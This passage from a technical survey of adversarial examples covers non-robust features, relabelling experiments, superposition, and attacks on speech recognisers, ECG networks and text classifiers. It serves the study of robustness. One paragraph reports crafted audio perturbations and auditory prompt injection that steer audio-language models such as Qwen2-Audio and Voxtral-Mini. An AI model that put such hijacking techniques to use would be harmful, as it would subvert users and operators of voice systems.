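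Recordings from monkeys allow a more direct test, because experimenters can measure how individual neurons respond. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an area involved in recognising objects. The team used artificial networks to design small changes to pictures that would alter a neuron's response as much as possible. The neurons were about as sensitive to such changes as comparable units in adversarially trained networks. But a monkey's judgement draws on many neurons, so a perturbation that disturbs one of them need not change what the animal sees.

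## The rival explanation from useful but fragile features

According to the coverage explanation, a network's answer to a crafted image is an accident, because nothing in the training data determined it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that the answer often has a basis in the data. Photographs contain faint patterns that go with their labels. People do not notice these patterns, but they help a network label new photographs correctly, so the network learns to rely on them. A small change to a photograph can replace one class's faint pattern with another's, and the network then gives the label the new pattern usually predicts.

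Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker makes the worst change allowed:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\, f(x)\right] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\right] > 0.$$

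A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

Suppose images differ in two independent measurements, A and B. One class averages 2 on A and 0.2 on B, and the other averages −2 and −0.2. Both measurements are normally distributed around these averages, with a standard deviation of 1 for A and 0.1 for B. Either measurement alone gives the right label 97.7% of the time. The most accurate rule weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, which gives A a weight of 2 and B a weight of 20. This cuts the error rate from 2.3% to 0.2%. It also cuts the distance from an average image to the decision boundary from 2 (using A alone) to 0.40, because a small change in B can now outweigh the evidence from A.

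This rule is already the best one for these two classes, so more training data would not change it. The fragility comes from the data's own structure and from training for accuracy alone. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for classes of this kind with a given total variance, vulnerability is lowest when the data vary equally in every direction.

### A training set with the wrong labels

To find out whether crafted changes contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on nothing else that could help it:

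1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. They assigned each training image a new class. In one version they chose it at random. In the other they followed a fixed rule that moved every class to the next one in the list, so that birds became "cat", cats became "deer" and deer became "dog".
3. They altered each image so that the network would give it the new class, with a change of L2 size at most 0.5. Spread evenly, that is about 2 out of 255 per colour value.
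4. They replaced the correct label with the new class. To a person, the training set now looked mislabelled.
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these images and labels only.
6. They tested it on ordinary, unaltered test images with their correct labels.

The new network labelled 63.3% of test images correctly in the random version and 43.7% in the fixed version, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. On a set of ImageNet photographs sorted into nine groups of animals, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%, compared with 96.6% after normal training.

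The fixed version is more surprising. In its training set, every image that looked like a cat had the label "deer", and the images labelled "cat" were birds with a faint change. A network that learned from what people can see would call ordinary cats "deer" and score close to zero. The new network could learn to recognise real cats only from the changes made to pictures of birds.

### What arbitrary answers would have taught

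If fragility came only from leftover starting weights, the experiment should turn out as it would for the linear classifier with 3,052 spare directions. The shortest attack on that classifier moved an image by 0.88 along spare directions and 0.16 along directions in which natural images vary. Suppose someone pushes every cat across the boundary and relabels it "truck", does the reverse with every truck, and trains a new linear classifier from zero weights. The new classifier learns that a certain spare direction predicts the label and that cat-like content means "truck". Ordinary test images do not vary in the spare direction, so only the second association affects their classification, and the classifier gets them all wrong. The 43.7% accuracy is therefore hard to reconcile with the claim that crafted changes exploit only arbitrary behaviour in unvisited regions.

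The random version is weaker evidence. With random labels, the visible content no longer points to the wrong class, so the classifier can learn something true about ordinary images from the small movement of 0.16 towards the new class. Goh measured this effect in *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019) by training a linear classifier on the altered CIFAR-10 images, using only ten features that he could prove were robust to small attacks. It scored 23.5% on ordinary test images after training on the random version, but 6.81%, worse than guessing, after training on the fixed version. He concluded that robust features explain a fair part of the random result and that fragile ones plausibly explain most of the fixed result.

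The formal definition of a useful but fragile feature cannot make this distinction. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh constructed a feature that meets the definition by adding a useless, fragile signal to a useful, robust one. The output of the linear classifier with leftover weights is such a feature. It predicts labels well, but its fragility comes entirely from the useless part. The relabelling experiment therefore supports a stronger claim than the definition requires, which is that the fragile part must itself carry information about real images.

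Eric Wallace, another critic, suggested that the new network was simply learning to imitate the old one through the labels, as in distillation. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, so the new one cannot be copying weights. They argued that if it copies features, those features must be useful on real images, or the new network would do badly on those images.

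### Attacks that teach nothing about real images

It is also possible to build adversarial examples without these useful patterns. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, attacked one network while requiring ten others, trained from different random starts, to keep giving the correct label. The search minimised

$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y),$$

where $L$ is the error, $f$ the network under attack, $t$ the wrong class, $y$ the correct one and $f_i$ the other networks. Under the usual limit of 8/255, the attack succeeded on 98.6% of images. Only 0.8% of the results also fooled a freshly trained network into giving the chosen class, compared with 52.1% for an ordinary attack.

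Nakkiran then repeated the fixed relabelling experiment with these images. This time the new network got only 2.5% of ordinary test images right and gave 75.9% of them the next class in the list. It had learned from the visible content, much as the linear example predicts. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated both kinds of experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and found a similar contrast. The table gives percentage accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images.

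| Study | Attack used to alter the training images | Random new class | Fixed new class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | Ordinary, L2 | 63.3 | 43.7 |
| Crawford and colleagues | Ordinary | 62.0 | 33.4 |
| Nakkiran | Ordinary, L2 | – | 33.2 |
| Nakkiran | Ordinary, L-infinity | – | 23.7 |
| Crawford and colleagues | Built to fool one network only | 11.3 | 7.8 |
| Nakkiran | Built to fool one network only, L2 | – | 2.8 |
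| Nakkiran | Built to fool one network only, L-infinity | – | 2.5 |

Even with an ordinary attack, the fragile patterns did not always outweigh the visible content. In Nakkiran's L-infinity version, the new network's predictions matched the visible content on 40.4% of test images and the fragile patterns on 23.7%.

Nakkiran also built a problem whose data contain no fragile patterns. Each image is all black or all white, with slight random noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white, a simple linear rule could withstand any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. A network was trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted nearly every label, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 was then enough to change its answer for almost every test image. To fit a white image labelled "black", the network had to use that image's pixel noise, which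 made its output change sharply in response to small changes in the pixels. After a single pass through the data, before it had memorised the wrong labels, the network was still robust. Its later fragility came from overfitting, as in Tanay and Griffin's account of boundary tilting.

The 2019 team, Engstrom and colleagues, accepted these results. They replied that they had never claimed that useful patterns cause every adversarial example. They argued that removing the accidents would not be enough, because networks would still rely on fragile patterns that help them classify ordinary images.

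### How common each kind is

Crawford and colleagues estimated how often an ordinary attack uses patterns that other networks share. For each CIFAR-10 network they attacked, they trained four more of the same design from different random starts. They measured how far an attack shifted the average output of these four, then divided that shift by the typical difference in output between ordinary images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the other networks also respond to the altered image as if it belonged to a different class, while a score near 0 means the attack exploits a quirk of one network.

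When each colour value could change by at most 1/255, between 23% and 64% of successful attacks counted as quirks, depending on whether the cut-off was 0.01 or 0.10. When the limit was 8/255, at most 0.2% did. The quirks still exist at the larger limit, since any change within 1/255 is also within 8/255, but a gradient search evidently finds the shared patterns instead.

The two kinds also respond differently to random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts. Ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time, while 85.7% of those built to fool one network went back to the original label. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that keeps the error low even when the weights shift slightly, removed most of the quirks, cutting their share at 1/255 from 23.1% to 0.5% at the strictest cut-off. But it did not make the shared patterns harder to alter, as the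 average L2 change needed stayed at 0.38.

The score is based on the assumption that whatever networks share comes from the data. Networks of the same design might also share some arbitrary behaviour in regions the data does not cover, which would be miscounted as a pattern in the data. The relabelling results make this unlikely to be the full explanation, but they were not obtained for each attack separately.

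### Whether the patterns help other kinds of training

Ilyas and colleagues also made training sets meant to keep only the features a particular network uses. For each original image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the network's last internal layer responded as it did to the original. An ordinary network produced a fragile set, and an adversarially trained one produced a robust set. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the procedure, ordinary training gave 81.5% accuracy on normal test images with the fragile set and 84.5% with the robust set. The robust set also raised robust accuracy at 3/255 to 42.2%, from 3.7% with the original images, but robust accuracy at 8/255 was only 2.0%. Changing only the training images can therefore make a network less fragile, at least against weak attacks.

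In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether the fragile set is useful outside ordinary training with labels. They trained networks without labels in three ways, by matching different views of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, or removing added noise. After each, they trained a linear classifier on the features the network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with normal images. Across these three methods and ordinary training, the lowest ratio on CIFAR-10 was 0.791 for the robust set and 0.307 for the fragile set. In the original 2019 experiments, which used only ordinary training, the two sets gave similar accuracy on normal test images, 85.4% for the robust set and 82.3% for the fragile one.

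Li and colleagues conclude that the fragile patterns are shortcuts specific to one way of training. Attacks also transferred easily between label-trained networks of different designs, but poorly between networks trained in different ways. These findings limit what one can say about the patterns, but they do not refute the original claim. A shortcut that predicts the labels of new photographs is still a real regularity in those photographs, and training on labels favors its use.

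Fragile patterns may also be related to what people see. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A network that gives too much weight to such a part could change its answer when an attacker alters only that part.

### More features than dimensions

Ilyas and colleagues attribute fragile features to the data, but a feature's fragility may also depend on how a network stores it. Each layer represents an image as a list of numbers. A layer with 20 numbers can store 20 features as directions at right angles to one another. It can store more if the directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. Overlap does little harm when only a few features are present in each image.

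In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that attackers exploit this overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, increasing that feature by $a_i$ also changes the reading of feature $j$ by $a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$. With 100 directions of length 1 in a 20-dimensional layer, the typical overlap $v_i \cdot v_j$ must be at least 0.2 in size. If an attacker changes each of the other 99 features by 0.05, with signs chosen so that all the effects on feature $j$ add up, the total is $99 \times 0.05 \times 0.2 \approx 1$, as much as switching feature $j$ fully on. With random signs, most of the effects would cancel and leave a total of about 0.1, which is also why random pixel noise is less effective than an aligned change.

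Gorton and Lewis tested this on small toy networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. When features were present less often, the networks stored more of them in superposition and generally became easier to attack. Vulnerability dropped, however, in a range where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Making the networks more robust through adversarial training also reduced superposition.

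For a real network, ResNet18 on ImageNet, Gorton and Lewis could only vary robustness. They measured superposition indirectly, using sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of features. The autoencoders did this more accurately for robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. But robust networks may discard more detail, which would also make their activity easier to rebuild. In another test, a multi-step attack on ResNet18 raised the number of active features in the last stage from about 126 to 351, as would be expected if attacks work by pushing many features at once.

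Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a toy task in which the predicted attack can be written down. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network first compresses the input with a matrix $W_e$ and then scores each class $c$ with a vector $w_c$. The most effective L2 change from class $j$ to class $k$ is proportional to

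$$W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j).$$

Attacks found by gradient search had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this direction, where 1 is a perfect match. When the compressed layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network stored the classes at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Any change large enough to alter this network's answer also altered the correct answer. Superposition is therefore enough to cause vulnerability in this task.

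The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the output. They used the overlap between class directions to predict how an attack would shift the scores of classes other than the original and the target, then compared the predictions with the actual shifts. With ten CIFAR-10 classes in two dimensions, the correlation was 0.89, but with ten dimensions it fell to 0.16. The correlation measures how closely attacks follow the pattern of overlap, not how much vulnerability the overlap causes. The network with two dimensions was also much less accurate on ordinary images (58.7% against 89.3%). In networks without the narrow layer, stronger weight decay made the last layer use fewer dimensions and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay can therefore increase overlap even though it shrinks unused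 starting weights. Stevinson and colleagues state that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

### Cues that conflict only under attack

Under the strict version of the coverage explanation, a crafted change exploits weights that the data never determined, while under the 2019 account it exploits weights the network learned because they help with real photographs. The fixed relabelling result favours the 2019 account for ordinary attacks, but Nakkiran's construction shows that accidental weaknesses also exist.

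Both accounts can still apply to the same image. After an attack, a picture may combine the visible shape of a cat with the faint pattern of a deer. In ordinary photographs the two cues nearly always agree, so training rarely shows the network which one to follow when they conflict. If each cue alone separates the classes perfectly, a rule based on either one fits the data equally well. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple problem in which ordinary training picks an accurate but fragile rule, although an equally accurate robust one exists. CIFAR-10 may be similar, since its classes are far enough apart for a robust rule to exist. The data would then leave the choice open because they lack images in which the cues conflict, and separately trained networks would often make the same choice because the faint patterns are useful.

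The superposition explanation also depends on feature combinations that do not occur in natural images. Attackers need those combinations, so Stevinson and colleagues expect attacks on overlapping features to leave the data manifold. More photographs of the same kind would not supply the combinations, but a layer with more dimensions could reduce the overlap.

The accounts disagree more sharply about longer training. Haldar and colleagues expect it to make networks more robust by giving more weight to features like the beak in their example of birds and insects. Measurement B resembles the beak, but in the example with A and B, gradient descent started from zero learns A first, and the boundary moves closer to the images as the weight on B grows. Longer training would therefore make that classifier more accurate but more fragile.

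## Speech and other recorded signals

Ten seconds of speech, recorded at 16,000 samples a second, is a list of 160,000 numbers, slightly longer than the list for a 224 by 224 colour photograph. Each number can take 65,536 values, so there are more than $10^{770{,}000}$ possible ten-second recordings. Whisper, OpenAI's 2022 speech recogniser, was trained on 680,000 hours of sound, or about 245 million ten-second clips. If fragility comes from high-dimensional input and sparse training data, rather than from something specific to images, speech recognisers should also tolerate noise and fail on crafted perturbations.

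A recogniser returns a sequence of words, so researchers usually score it by word error rate. They count the words it replaced, left out or added, and divide by the number of words in the correct transcript. The rate can exceed 100% if the recogniser adds many words. They measure the strength of a disturbance $\delta$ by comparing it with the speech $x$:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{\|x\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}.$$

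The signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels (dB), compares the L2 size of the speech with that of the disturbance. At 0 dB the two are equal. At 20 dB the disturbance is a tenth as large as the speech, and at 40 dB a hundredth.

### Noise, rooms and accents

Current speech recognisers make few mistakes on clean speech read aloud. *Emilia2* (2026) reports a word error rate of 2.35% for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B on LibriSpeech's clean test set of audiobook recordings. Moderate random noise does little harm. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026), Gaussian noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, or about a third the amplitude of the speech, had little effect on overall error rates.

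Strong reverberation raised the error rates of some models in the same tests. *Whisper-RIR-Mega* (2026) compares 1,600 recordings with and without room echo. The echo added 2.3 percentage points to the error rate of Whisper-large-v3 and 15.5 points to that of the much smaller Whisper-tiny. Even without echo, the Whisper models had error rates of 29% to 55% on these recordings. Whisper-large-v3 normally does far better (4.08% on one standard English test), so the recordings or the scoring must be unusual, and the increases may differ in other tests.

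Meetings are much harder to transcribe than audiobooks. In *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026), Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had an error rate of 33.1% on clean meeting recordings and 43.4% on noisy ones. The error rate rose from 30.4% to 35.8% for ElevenLabs Scribe v2 and from 31.7% to 50.3% for Deepgram Nova-3. For all three systems, most errors on the noisy recordings were missing words.

How much an accent or a language matters depends heavily on the recogniser. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) tested many recognisers under 114 kinds of disturbance. One of them, Canary, had an error rate of 3.2% on Spanish audiobooks, but accented Spanish raised it by 205 points. Whisper's large version was the least affected by accented Spanish. On Hindi recordings from 1,103 speakers, *Emilia2* reports error rates of 26.8% for Whisper-large-v3 and 13.2% for a smaller model,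 IndicConformer. The speech was clear enough for another recogniser to do much better, so these failures probably reflect gaps in training.

More training data does not reliably close such gaps. Among the recognisers Shah and colleagues compared, the amount of training data had only a minor influence on robustness, while larger networks tended to be more robust. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), a survey, emphasises the variety of training data more than the amount, such as training on speech with many kinds and strengths of added noise.

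### Noise and attack at equal strength

Early attacks needed only small changes to the audio. Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?*, made a speech classifier return a chosen wrong label 87% of the time, and in 89% of cases the change did not affect what listeners heard. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked DeepSpeech, which transcribes whole sentences. They chose ten wrong sentences for each of 100 recordings, and DeepSpeech returned exactly the chosen sentence every time. On average, the loudest sample of the perturbation was 31 dB below the loudest sample of the speech, or about 3% of its size. Making DeepSpeech return no text took a perturbation of less than 0.6%.

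Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, tested Whisper with both noise and attacks. For the attacks in this table, they used 75 LibriSpeech recordings and aimed only to spoil the transcript. The figures are word error rates in per cent, and the Whisper models are the multilingual versions.

| Recogniser | Clean | White noise, 0 dB | Attack, 35 dB | Attack, 40 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
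| SpeechBrain | 2.4 | 89.1 | 75.9 | 63.2 |
| Whisper tiny | 5.8 | 93.2 | 103 | 96.1 |
| Whisper base | 3.4 | 77.9 | 90.3 | 80.4 |
| Whisper small | 2.0 | 52.0 | 75.4 | 61.5 |
| Whisper medium | 1.5 | 36.5 | 49.5 | 38.9 |
| Whisper large | 1.6 | 32.6 | 45.3 | 34.1 |

For every Whisper model, a crafted perturbation did slightly more harm than white noise a hundred times its size.

The flat-boundary formula predicts an even larger gap. Suppose each word takes up about 6,400 samples, as it would at 150 words a minute, and has its own flat boundary at distance $r$. Noise that gets a third of the words wrong must then have a standard deviation of about $2.3r$ per sample, so its length over one word is about $186r$. An attacker who moves only a third of the words, each by $r$, needs a root-mean-square length of about $0.58r$ per word, which makes the ratio about 320. The ratio may be smaller in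 practice partly because noise can turn a word into any of several similar words, so it has several boundaries to cross. The search for adversarial perturbations may also have missed smaller ones.

The comparison in the first row of the table comes closest to testing the effect of coverage. SpeechBrain's network was trained only on LibriSpeech's 960 hours of speech, while Whisper had about 700 times as much. SpeechBrain's network is somewhat smaller than Whisper small and does about as well on clean speech. Whisper small made far fewer errors in heavy noise (52.0% against 89.1%), but the two were almost equally easy to attack. More varied recordings therefore seem to have helped with noise but not with crafted perturbations.

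This also limits the geometric account of noise. If the boundaries were flat and equally close in both networks, both should tolerate noise equally well. At 0 dB they clearly do not, so training data can affect tolerance of very heavy noise even when the distance to the nearest errors stays about the same.

Olivier and Raj also attacked Whisper's language detector. A perturbation at 45 dB pushed the medium model's error rate above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, which had little training data. The attack did less damage in English and Italian, which had much more. This fits the coverage explanation, although a network that performs poorly in a language may also have less margin on ordinary recordings.

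Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, compared noise and attacks at the same strength of 20 dB on wav2vec 2.0, a speech recogniser that reads the raw waveform. Each disturbance covered only three seconds of a recording. White noise left the error rate within 0.2% of its clean level of about 2%. One fixed perturbation, applied to every recording, raised the error rate to 17.4%. A system that used the first second of audio to predict the coming words with a language model, and then disturbed the next three seconds, raised it to 35.6%. LibriSpeech's test recordings last about seven seconds on average, so most of the words in those three seconds were probably transcribed wrongly.

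Xie and colleagues also tried a gradient search with access to the entire recording and its correct transcript. It reached only 17.0%, slightly less than the fixed perturbation. A search with that much information should be able to match the other methods, so this one was evidently weak, and the recogniser's true worst case is probably higher than 35.6%.

Audio-language models, which answer questions about sound or respond to it in speech, have similar weaknesses. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, report a single perturbation that steers the answers of Qwen2-Audio across different recordings and speakers. They needed access only to the part of the model that processes sound, not to its language model. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026), crafted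 audio steered another model, Voxtral-Mini, with success rates above 85%. The attack reached 89% on one measure even when the crafted part made up 5% of a ten-minute clip.

### Whether hand-designed features protect

Older speech recognisers use a hand-designed front end that removes much of the detail in a recording, and an attacker gains nothing from changes that it removes. The front end cuts the sound into short frames, measures the energy in a few dozen frequency bands, takes logarithms and reduces the result to a short list of numbers. With 50 frames a second and 13 numbers per frame, a common choice, one second of sound shrinks from 16,000 numbers to 650.

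Carlini and Wagner call DeepSpeech end-to-end, which can be misleading because it computes hand-designed features of this kind before its neural network begins. Whisper also starts from energies in frequency bands. Under a stricter definition, only systems whose network takes the raw waveform, such as wav2vec 2.0, are end-to-end. The successful attacks on DeepSpeech and Whisper therefore passed through a hand-designed front end.

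The front end did make it harder to force DeepSpeech to output a chosen sentence. A single step along the gradient could spoil a transcript but could not produce a chosen one, which Carlini and Wagner attribute to the non-linear feature calculation and the network's recurrent layers, which process the frames in order. The error fell quickly at first and then levelled off. A search that recomputed the gradient at each step still succeeded every time. For chosen sentences, these results count against the strict linear account of adversarial examples.

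Logarithms can also amplify small changes. If a perturbation matches the speech in amplitude and phase in a quiet frequency band, the energy there quadruples and its natural logarithm rises by 1.39. In a band where the speech has a hundred times the amplitude, the same perturbation raises the logarithm by only 0.02. The front end removes perturbations in many directions but makes the features sensitive to others, as in the earlier example of a measurement that multiplies a pattern by 10.

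*Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2018) asserts that end-to-end recognisers are more susceptible than traditional ones. As evidence, it cites attacks on two neural systems, without comparing them with traditional recognisers. *Imperio* (2019) describes attacks that also fooled hybrid recognisers, which combine a neural network with an older statistical model of speech. These attacks worked even when a loudspeaker played the altered sound in a room.

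For their benchmark, Shah and colleagues attacked LibriSpeech recordings at four strengths from 40 to 10 dB and averaged the rise in word error rate. The average rise was between 44 and 61 points for the wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT models, which take raw waveforms, and between 44 and 97 points for the Whisper models, which take spectrograms. In this rough comparison, the type of input made no clear difference.

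Shah and colleagues conclude that the wav2vec models were the most robust to attack, although they performed poorly on speech with accents or room echo. That ranking depends mostly on a second collection, of TED talks, where the attack added only 17.9 points for wav2vec 2.0 large but 63.6 for Whisper large. On LibriSpeech the two were almost level, at 44.3 and 43.6. This difference between the collections could also arise if the attack happened to work badly on one combination of network and recordings.

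Neither result shows that reducing the waveform to hand-designed features protects a recogniser from attack, because the recognisers also differ in size, training data and the way they produce words. A fair test would train the same network twice, once on waveforms and once on hand-designed features, and attack both equally hard.

### Why a chosen sentence is easy to lose

To make a recogniser return a chosen sentence, an attacker has to get every character right. Suppose the sentence has $n$ characters, each at distance $m$ from the boundary where it would change. If noise with standard deviation $s$ affects them independently, the whole sentence survives with probability

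$$\Phi\left(\frac{m}{s}\right)^n.$$

If each of the 30 characters in an attacker's chosen sentence has a 90% chance of surviving added random noise, the whole sentence survives only 4% of the time. In an ordinary recording, each character may have a 99.9% chance, which raises the figure for the sentence to 97%. This may be why Carlini and Wagner found that random noise too weak to disturb the transcript of normal speech still destroyed the sentences their attack was meant to produce. Similarly, in *Never Stop Speaking* (2026), an attack on speech language models gradually lost its effect as added random noise approached the size of the perturbation.

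Noise of the same L2 size as the attack moves a ten-second recording along any single direction by only about 1/400 of that size. Such noise can therefore undo the attack only if at least one boundary is extremely close to the altered recording. Attackers leave a margin this thin when they shrink a perturbation until it barely works. When Carlini and Wagner made the perturbation about three times as large, the chosen sentence survived moderate noise. The region of recordings transcribed as the chosen sentence seems to be narrow near the original recording and wider further out. The 2013 picture of small pockets fits this region better than it fits the broad regions found around photographs, but it does not fit attacks that only make the transcript wrong.

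### What listeners hear

A sound can hide a quieter one close to it in pitch and time, an effect called masking. Neither L2 size nor the largest change to a single sample accounts for masking. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) placed perturbations where the speech would mask them. Every attack still produced the chosen sentence, and a study with listeners confirmed that the changes were effectively inaudible. Masking lets an attacker make larger inaudible changes than the decibel figure suggests, especially if the recogniser's features are sensitive to quiet bands that people do not notice.

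Some attacks on speech are audible. The perturbations in *TransferBreaker* (2026) were 27 dB below the speech, or about 1/500 of its energy. The speech stayed almost perfectly intelligible, but a faint hiss could remain in the pauses. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) compares its perturbations to the background noise of a café and claims only that they do not spoil normal use. Listeners gave the sound quality a score of 3.01. Attacks this noticeable show a difference between people and recognisers, but the evidence that very small changes can fool a recogniser comes from quieter attacks.

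A larger disturbance can also mislead people. In *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2021), five recognisers had an average word error rate of 64% when a vocal mask was laid over the speech, while people transcribing the same recordings got 28% of the words wrong.

### Transfer and playback through air

Attacks transfer less readily between speech recognisers than between image classifiers. Xie and colleagues applied perturbations made for wav2vec 2.0 to HuBERT and raised its error rate from about 2% to as much as 19%. Perturbations made for HuBERT transferred less well, raising wav2vec 2.0's error rate to at most 12%. None of four attacks tried on Whisper-small changed its error rate by more than about 1.5 percentage points. Xie and colleagues point out that wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT have similar front ends for raw waveforms and predict letters frame by frame, whereas Whisper starts from frequency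 bands and can use surrounding words to override damaged sound.

*Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications* (2017) reached a similar view about networks that judge how a person speaks instead of what they say. Attacks transferred between two networks with different later layers, and the paper suggests that their identical first layers had learned similar filters. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) disputes that similarity between models is the main factor in transfer. It argues that many attacks fit one recogniser too closely, and that perturbations made to withstand noise transfer better. Attacks meant to produce a chosen sentence transfer badly for the same reason they survive noise badly, which is that the recogniser has to return every character correctly.

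Playing an altered recording aloud adds another obstacle. The loudspeaker, room and microphone blend the sound with delayed and weakened copies of itself. If $h$ describes this blending, the recogniser receives

$$h * (x+\delta) = h*x + h*\delta,$$

where $*$ stands for the blending operation. The speech is still recognisable, but the perturbation no longer has the exact shape that the search gave it. Carlini and Wagner's chosen sentences did not survive playback. Qin and colleagues made perturbations that withstood simulated rooms, and those in *Imperio* worked in real ones, even without a direct line between loudspeaker and microphone. The *Imperio* attacks were more accurate when they could add more audible noise. Playback therefore makes an attack harder without removing the weakness.

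### Electrocardiograms

An electrocardiogram records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. A ten-second recording with 12 channels and 500 samples a second has 60,000 numbers. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification* cites three networks that identify abnormal heart rhythms with accuracies between 97.05% and 99.4% on standard datasets. The review *Deep Learning Applications in 12-lead Electrocardiogram and Echocardiogram* warns that changes invisible to a doctor can still make such networks misclassify a recording.

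These networks' tolerance of natural noise is less certain than that of speech recognisers. *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise* examines this tolerance and reports that no earlier work had done so directly. High accuracy on a standard collection of recordings does not establish that a network tolerates natural noise in general, since the recordings may contain only a few kinds. To test the coverage explanation, researchers would need to apply noise and crafted perturbations of equal strength to the same network, as in the speech experiments.

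*Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* describes the coverage explanation as an early view. It also notes that networks often do well on new data yet fail on slightly altered training examples, so being close to a training example is not enough to protect an input.

### Which of the four claims hold for sound

The speech results most strongly support the fourth claim, that an attacker can find errors that noise does not cause. The comparison at 20 dB tests this directly, and the attacks on Whisper give the same result with much smaller perturbations.

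The third claim, that natural variation stays within the range of inputs covered by training, does not always hold for speech, just as it does not for images. Canary failed on accented Spanish without any attacker. The gap in noise tolerance between Whisper and SpeechBrain suggests that broader training extends the covered range.

Simple counting shows that the first claim holds for sound, but as with images, the count alone does not explain fragility. The second claim, that behaviour elsewhere is unconstrained, fits the finding that Whisper's extra data did not make it harder to attack. That finding would fit equally well if the model relied on useful but fragile patterns in speech, because more natural recordings would contain those patterns too. Repeating the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues with recordings could help distinguish between the two explanations.

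## Text and board games

An attacker can darken a pixel by 1/255 but cannot change a word by a similarly small amount. Language models read and predict text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible texts of 100 tokens. Training text covers almost none of them, but as with images, the count alone does not explain why a model would fail on the rest. Go positions are also discrete, since each point on the board is empty, black or white. Both cases therefore test how much of the coverage explanation still holds when arbitrarily small changes are impossible.

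### Distance between texts

The simplest substitute for L2 size is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements of characters, words or tokens that turns one text into another. Because edit distance is always a whole number, every text has a finite list of nearest neighbours. For a 100-token text, about 5 million others differ by one replaced token, 12 trillion by two, and $10^{60}$ by ten. If at least one single-token replacement changes a classifier's answer, random single-token replacements will include one at least once in 5 million tries on average, a guarantee that doesn't hold for random noise on pixels.

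Edit distance is a poor measure of how much a text's meaning changes. Deleting "not" from a film review is a tiny edit, but it can reverse the correct label, and a classifier that keeps its original answer would then be wrong.

Embedding distance is closer to the measures used for images. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, which is adjusted during training. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, uses 768 numbers per token. An attacker can compute a gradient with respect to these numbers, but a small step along it ends at a point that corresponds to no token. The 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary are isolated points, so the attacker has to jump from one to another, and the gradient is only informative near the starting point.

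HotFlip, a standard attack on text, uses the gradient to rank possible replacements. If $e_i$ is the embedding of the current token and $e_t$ that of a candidate, the estimated rise in the error $J$ is

$$(e_t - e_i)\cdot\nabla_{e_i} J.$$

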